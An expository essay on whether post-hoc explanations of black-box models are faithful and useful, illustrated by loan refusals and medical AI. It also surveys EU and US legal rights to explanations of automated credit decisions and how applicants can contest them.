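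The result also depends on how confident she is in the model before she sees an explanation. If clinical trials had already made her 85% sure of it, she would operate without any explanation, and a convincing one would change nothing. An unconvincing one would wrongly put her off in a tenth of cases, lowering her total over 100 models from 25 to 22.5, a much smaller loss than before. If hospital policy obliged her to follow the model in every case, the explanation could not affect the outcome.

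### Does an explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that computed exactly what the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. A separate explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere.

A simple stand-in for a complicated model will be imperfect, but a statement about the model can still be exactly true. For example, "You would have got the loan with a balance of $14,000" describes the model's output for one input. It leaves out nearly everything else about the model, but that makes it false only if it is presented as complete.

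Rudin also approves of partial explanations when they come from a readable model. One example is a credit model that refuses a loan if any of three conditions holds:

- The credit history is too short and includes at least one bad past trade.
- There are at least four bad past trades.
- There is at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades.

A client with four bad trades needs to see only the condition about them, because that condition is enough to refuse her whatever else is in her file. This would be true even if the model had hundreds of conditions. The bank can read the condition directly from the model and know that it decides the case. A LIME explanation is also partial, but its problem is that nothing guarantees that the features it shows decide the case.

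An explanation can also be true but too incomplete to be useful. In an example from Rudin, a photograph's saliency maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. The network may have used the highlighted region, but that does not explain how it chose between the two labels. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

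### Useful falsehoods

Some philosophers defend explanations that are partly false. Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that post-hoc methods leave people with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) responds to the objection that such methods offer only rationalisations. Fleisher accepts that LIME computes a different function from the network and sometimes disagrees with it, but argues that it can still give real understanding.

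The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, assumes that molecules never interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects the result. The false assumption makes the law simple and shows which factors can be ignored. Fleisher argues that LIME does something similar when it gives unimportant features a weight of zero. LIME also considers only small changes to the input, which are the changes a loan applicant is most likely to be able to make.

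Sullivan agrees that an explanation isn't faulty just because it is false, but wants evidence that a particular distortion is harmless. The gas law's distortion is harmless because it makes no difference to the answer. In 2021, a model built by the Dutch health institute treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much farther. This simplification saved computation, but it changed the answer by putting a disproportionate share of the blame for pollution on farms, and it was later dropped.

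Sullivan proposes one test that removes any combination of the features an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the decision stays the same. Suppose LIME attributes the applicant's refusal to her income and balance, and gives her age a weight of zero. If the bank's model would refuse her at any age, the zero is a harmless idealisation, but if it would accept her at 35, the explanation has left out a feature that affects the decision. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied this test. The sufficiency score comes close, but it removes all the unlisted features at once instead of trying every combination.

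Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail as idealisations. In one comparison the paper cites, even the best feature-importance method reached only about 85% agreement with the black box. People who use the gas law also know enough physics to see where it stops working, but most people who receive an explanation of a model don't know enough to see where the explanation fails. The idealisation defence therefore applies only when readers know an explanation's limits, so it doesn't answer the worse-than-none argument, which concerns readers who don't.

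Fleisher allows that current methods may be poorly supported in many of their uses, and claims only that nothing in principle prevents them from giving understanding. This defence also does not excuse an explanation that names the wrong reason. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low when the decision was based on something else, Fleisher holds that the bank has not given her the explanation she is owed.

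### Are readable models as accurate?

Rudin proposes avoiding the problem by using models that people can read. If a readable model is just as accurate, it is a better choice for the organisation than a black box with a false explanation. Whether it is as accurate depends on whether the data is tables, images or text.

Rudin has strong evidence for tabular data. The short list of rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. In 2018, the organisers of a credit-scoring contest asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models performed as well as the black boxes.

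A small model also reduces the chance of clerical error. If people mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

Rudin suggests that accurate, readable models are likely to exist in many fields because limited data usually permit many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large, varied set probably includes a simple one. This is a hypothesis about typical data, so a bank may not find such a model for its own loans.

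Cinà and colleagues still argued in 2025 that simple algorithms need not be less accurate than complex ones, especially with well-prepared features, though they accept that some simple algorithms are less accurate. Their examples, both from before 2020, are the recidivism rules and a stroke score that matched the most accurate algorithms it was compared with. In Spieker and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the most accurate models were tree-based rather than neural networks, but a model that averages hundreds of trees is no easier to read than a network. The evidence supports trying a readable model on any tabular data, but not assuming that it will match the best black box.

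Rudin also proposes requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Anyone could then see how much accuracy the black box added.

For images, Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains and suggests changing their design. A prototype network learns typical parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. This explanation is not post-hoc, because it describes the calculation the network uses to choose. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were derived from.

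But the network also learns its own measure of similarity. A reader can see that it matched one head to another, but not whether it used colour, shape or something in the background. Some medical models, such as the melanoma classifier that decided from named features, also have partly built-in explanations.

The claim has the least support for text. The New York project used written repair reports, but its final models relied on meaningful features that people had constructed from the data. This can work when the task is narrow. No short scoring rule can take an unfamiliar case description and produce a possible diagnosis, as GPT-4 did for the radiologists. For such work, the alternative to a black box with post-hoc explanations may be a narrower task or no model at all. Anyone choosing between them has to weigh the harm of a misleading explanation against the loss of what the model does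 well.

### Testing the model instead of explaining the decision

Some medical researchers would keep black-box models but drop the explanations of single decisions. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) reports that Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued for this in 2021. They accept that explanations can help developers, but think clinicians should rely on thorough tests of the whole system in many different populations. These tests should show that patients do better and that marginalised groups are not disproportionately affected.

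One reason is what Holm calls the interpretability gap. A heatmap shows which part of a lung image mattered, but not what about it mattered. The doctor has to infer that, and she is likely to assume the model relied on what she would have looked for. This could make *b* high in the earlier example, because a vague map can look convincing whether or not the model is sound.

Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, and lithium's effect on mood is still not well understood. Plausible but false explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. People who put accuracy first conclude that choosing a less accurate model because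 it is easier to interpret can harm patients.

A model for predicting pneumonia deaths rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra care saved many of them. Caruana and colleagues took this as a reason to prefer a model that they could read and correct. Defenders of accuracy reply that the model was right about the risk under the care patients usually received, and would be dangerous only if someone used it to decide who needed intensive care. They would approve each model only for the tasks on which it had been tested, much as regulators approve drugs for particular conditions.

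That rule would prevent the misuse if everyone followed it. But a trial that used the model to assign intensive care would have put patients with asthma at risk, whereas reading the model revealed the danger beforehand. Cinà and colleagues similarly call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, and they want both. Trials are slow and expensive, and explanations can help developers discard implausible models before a trial starts.

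Cinà and colleagues also compare misused explanations to p-values, which researchers often misinterpret but have not abandoned. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend. A p-value gives the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. The doctor in the earlier example doesn't know the equivalent for explanations, which is how often a convincing one appears when the model is unsound.

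Holm argues that validation is not enough when doctor and patient decide together. Suppose an AI system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. She needs to know why this is likely to work better than the alternatives, so she can weigh it against what matters to her. Being told the system is usually right does not help her do that. Holm allows that validated accuracy may be enough for some other medical decisions.

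This is a good argument for giving her reasons, but it does not show that the available explanation is true. If the explanation is wrong about why the system recommended the operation, she will consent on false grounds. She would be better informed if her doctor told her that no one knows why the system recommended it and then described the trial results for each treatment.

### People make up reasons too

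Hatherley and colleagues ask why software should meet a higher standard than people. Human experts' explanations can be biased or encourage overconfidence, and they often do not match how the experts reached their judgements, yet medicine depends on them. Post-hoc explanations can likewise be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. In one study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they saw saliency maps as well as the model's predictions, and they became more likely to overrule the model when it was wrong.

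That result is evidence against a general claim that unfaithful explanations do harm, but it doesn't conflict with the worse-than-none argument, which applies only when readers can't tell good advice from bad. Hatherley and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce over-reliance, such as making users wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before they see the AI's. They also suggest showing several recommendations instead of one, but this needs testing in each setting, since the radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five diagnoses followed its errors more often than those who saw a single diagnosis.

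The comparison with people is also a reason to distrust human explanations more, and institutions already limit how much anyone has to rely on them. Patients can get a second opinion, defendants can appeal, and a colleague can ask a doctor how she would treat a slightly different case. Doctors also make different mistakes, whereas a single model can repeat the same mistake, with the same reassuring explanation, in every hospital that uses it. Human failures don't excuse the model's, and it would be fair to hold both to the same standard, for example by testing whether the reasons they give predict their later decisions.

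Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who claims to reject a proposal because there is no money for it, when the real reason is that it might change the manager's own role. Lack of money may be a good justification, but the manager would still say no if the money appeared. Hatherley and colleagues concede that insincere justifications cannot reliably guide action. The bank's letter could mislead the refused applicant in the same way. Low savings may be a good reason to refuse a loan, but if they were not the model's reason, she could spend two years saving $10,000 and the bank could refuse her again. Without the letter, she might have asked for the real reason or applied to another bank.

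## Laws that require an explanation

European and US laws require lenders to explain some refusals, so an applicant who doubts the bank's letter may have a legal right to a better one. Some parts of these laws require the explanation to be accurate, for example by covering the procedure "actually applied", and others require that an ordinary person can understand it. A short, clear letter can easily fail the accuracy requirement.

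### A phone contract for €10 a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

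The firm had sent her only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score indicated very good credit standing, the opposite of the assessment that had lost her the contract. In 2019 an Austrian court held that the firm had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. But the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had done enough, although it had sent her nothing more.

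CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what a sufficient explanation would contain. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula behind the score, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court worried that without such a check, a firm could send people false information.

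It referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand which of her data the firm used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she could not follow either. But the firm cannot use the complexity of the calculation as a reason not to explain it. If the result it sent her differed from that of the real assessment, it must explain the difference too.

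The word "actually" makes this a duty of faithfulness, because a clear account of some other calculation would not satisfy it. "Procedure" might suggest the model's internal computation. However, the Court also said that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result, which describes the model's behaviour. If that is enough, a bank could send the same explanation whether it used network B or network C, which compute the same function by different steps.

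The suggestion suits counterfactual explanations better than SHAP values, because a bank can check a counterfactual by running its model, while SHAP values do not show whether a different balance would have changed the decision. If a language model wrote its own reasons for the refusal, the bank would have to test them before presenting them as the principles actually applied. The Court did not discuss any of these methods, so national courts may see them differently.

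The Court also did not rule that CK must receive enough information to check the explanation herself. She can check her own data under a separate part of the same right of access. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. If the firm thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much she may see. A judge or regulator may therefore be able to compare an explanation with the model, which an applicant can seldom do. But few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 contract that far, and the Court's ruling came more than five years after CK's first victory in an Austrian court.

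### Newer European rights

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems. They can ask the organisation that used the system for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI systems, notes that the article also covers decisions in which a human took part. A loan applicant could therefore use it if a loan officer refused her after reading the network's recommendation, whereas the GDPR right might not apply.

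It is unclear whether she can use Article 86 in December 2026. The act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and its amended list of dates, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, makes no exception for the chapter containing Article 86. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. However, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027.

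The postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an overview by the think tank FPF. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system until those rules apply, and so does not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. A loan applicant could reply that an annex to the act already lists credit scoring, and that lawmakers could have included Article 86 among the postponed rules if they wanted to delay it. The recital that gives the reasons for the delay does not mention Article 86.

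Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, a consumer can ask for a person to intervene if a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether she can repay a loan. She is then entitled to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. The directive required member states to apply these rules through their national laws from 20 November 2026.

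This wording requires an explanation that a consumer can understand, but does not explicitly require a faithful one. This gap matters less for fully automated refusals, because the Court's interpretation of the GDPR also applies to them. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An applicant for an ordinary consumer loan may therefore get more from the directive and the GDPR than from the AI Act.

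### Principal reasons in the United States

In the US, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. Shanklin and colleagues, who compared the ways researchers score faithfulness, use these notices to study how a legal setting can narrow the choice of which scores to use.

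The official interpretation of Regulation B requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" by the lender. If the lender uses a scoring system, the notice may name only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason. A surrogate that relied on race to imitate a model with no race input would produce notices that break this rule. A letter would also break it by giving the risk of unemployment as a reason when the model had received only the applicant's age, income and balance.

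Under the US rule, the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can say "account balance too low" without stating what balance would have been sufficient. The rule therefore requires accuracy about which factors mattered but little detail about them, while the Court of Justice's suggestion concerns how different data would have affected the decision.

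Congress required the notices because it expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state their reasons, and because it wanted applicants to be able to correct errors and improve their chances. An unfaithful notice defeats the first purpose, since a lender could refuse someone because of her race and give a harmless factor as the reason.

In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular confirming that lenders must give accurate reasons for their decisions even when a complex algorithm makes them. It withdrew this and a later circular in 2025. In April 2026 it published a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. According to Shanklin and colleagues, who consulted the regulation in June 2026, neither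 the withdrawal nor the new rule affected the duty to give accurate principal reasons.

### How one bank would choose the reasons

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank has applied for a patent on it. They group related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. They compare the applicant's score with that of a reference profile that the model would approve, and use Shapley values to divide the difference among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

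The reference can change the result. Suppose a scoring rule gives two points for every $1,000 in an applicant's account and half a point for every $1,000 of income. The refused applicant has $4,000 and earns $50,000.

| Reference profile | Points she loses on balance | Points she loses on income | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely approved: balance $13,000, income $54,000 | 18 | 2 | Balance |
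| Comfortably approved: balance $15,000, income $100,000 | 22 | 25 | Income |

Both rows use the same rule and applicant, and both calculations are correct. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the approval line is better suited to this setting. The notice has to explain why the bank refused her instead of approving her, and she needs to know where she fell short of qualifying, not how she differs from a much richer customer. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows a reference like this, although the researchers illustrated it with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input.

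This is a good argument about what the notice is for, but the law does not require lenders to follow it. The other official example compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, including those the lender refused, and the interpretation does not require either method.

It is even less clear what the bank should do when two factors matter only together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a higher score means a higher risk of default. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the score, but only if the applicant has both. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in her file.

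| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. Suppose her score is 3.5 above the limit for approval. Correcting either named factor would not get her the loan, but correcting her credit use would. If the bank had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

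Ranking the factors by the last column would solve this problem but create another. If the penalty of 4 applied to anyone with either a short history or heavy credit use, an applicant with both would gain nothing by correcting only one. Both factors would score 0, and the notice might mention neither. Shapley values would still give each factor 2. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law does not settle how a bank should treat joint effects, and that a bank using Shapley values needs to justify the choice. Until regulators clarify this, two banks could give different principal reasons for the same refusal by the same model, and each could defend its notice as accurate.

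### What the model did and whether it was right

A faithful explanation can tell the applicant what the model did, but to overturn the refusal she has to show that the decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that common explanation methods rarely give her the evidence to do so.

They judge a bank by its own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so refusing someone who would have repaid is a mistake. Because the bank cannot know in advance who will repay, it lends to people whose chance of repaying is above some threshold, say 60%. A refusal is then also a mistake if the applicant's true chance, given the facts about her, was above 60% and the model estimated it below.

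Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows a rejected applicant that the model would have approved someone just like her with $100 more in the account. She objects that two such similar people should get the same decision. If she is right, the model made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake could be approving the other person. Any bank that uses a threshold has to treat some nearly identical people differently, so her objection cannot be right about every such pair.

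LIME helps a refused loan applicant even less. In one of Freiesleben and colleagues' examples, it shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chance of approval. This looks like a fault in the model, whose estimates are probably wrong for some people like her. But correcting it might raise the model's estimate for her only from 42% to 45%, and the bank would still refuse her.

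Freiesleben and colleagues describe better evidence that an applicant rejected by a bank could use to challenge the decision. She could show that the bank's records about her are wrong and that the correct ones would lead to approval. She could also produce relevant facts that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Or she could show that other models, equally well supported by the data, would have approved her.

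The bank could reply to the last of these that it has to use some model, and that disagreement between good models may show only that her case is close. But if her case is close, the bank would find it hard to claim that her record required a refusal.

She would not find this evidence in a list of SHAP values. To find a wrong entry, she needs to see her file, and only the bank knows what its other models would have decided. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence. Once she finds a mistake, though, an explanation of the model's behaviour becomes useful. If the bank recorded her income as $40,000 instead of $50,000, running the model on the corrected record will show whether she would have got the loan without the mistake.

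### Counterfactuals as grounds for a challenge

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, offer a qualified defence of counterfactuals. They ask only for enough evidence to make the organisation review a decision, not enough to overturn it. By this standard, a sign that the model errs for people like the applicant might get her a review even though it does not show that her own refusal was wrong.

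The strongest case for counterfactual explanations is discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, that alone may be enough for him to demand that the employer revoke the decision. This would hold even if one more year of experience, a smaller change, would also have got him the interview. Freiesleben and colleagues' argument does not cover this case, because they leave aside challenges to the decision-maker's own principles. A lender could be breaking the law by using race in a model even if it made predictions of repayment more accurate.

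Other cases need more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, a US job applicant with bipolar disorder, was the subject of a discrimination lawsuit over employers' use of personality tests. He had to show not only the counterfactual, that a better test result would have got him an interview, but also that his illness had lowered his result and was not relevant to the work. His record in earlier jobs helped show that the illness was not relevant, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have had no such record.

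Most lending models have no input for race, so nobody can test them by changing only the applicant's race. Such a model can still discriminate through a related input such as postcode, but the applicant would then have to show that postcode stands in for race. Huang and Grote also point out that a model may reject a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test every combination of protected characteristics. Two characteristics with two values each require three tests, and ten such characteristics require 1,023.

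A counterfactual that helps a rejected applicant reapply seldom helps her challenge the refusal. Advice about reapplying has to concern things she can change, such as her savings, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things she cannot change. The bank chooses which counterfactual to send, and it has little reason to choose one that she could use against it. A letter that recommends saving $10,000 could be true, understandable and faithful to the model's behaviour, but omit that she would have been approved with a different postcode.

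Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people choose a limited number of changes to test. The applicant could ask what the model would have decided with her correct income, or with the same finances and an address across town. She would not have to trust the bank's choice of reasons, but she would still have to trust the bank to run the same model that refused her.
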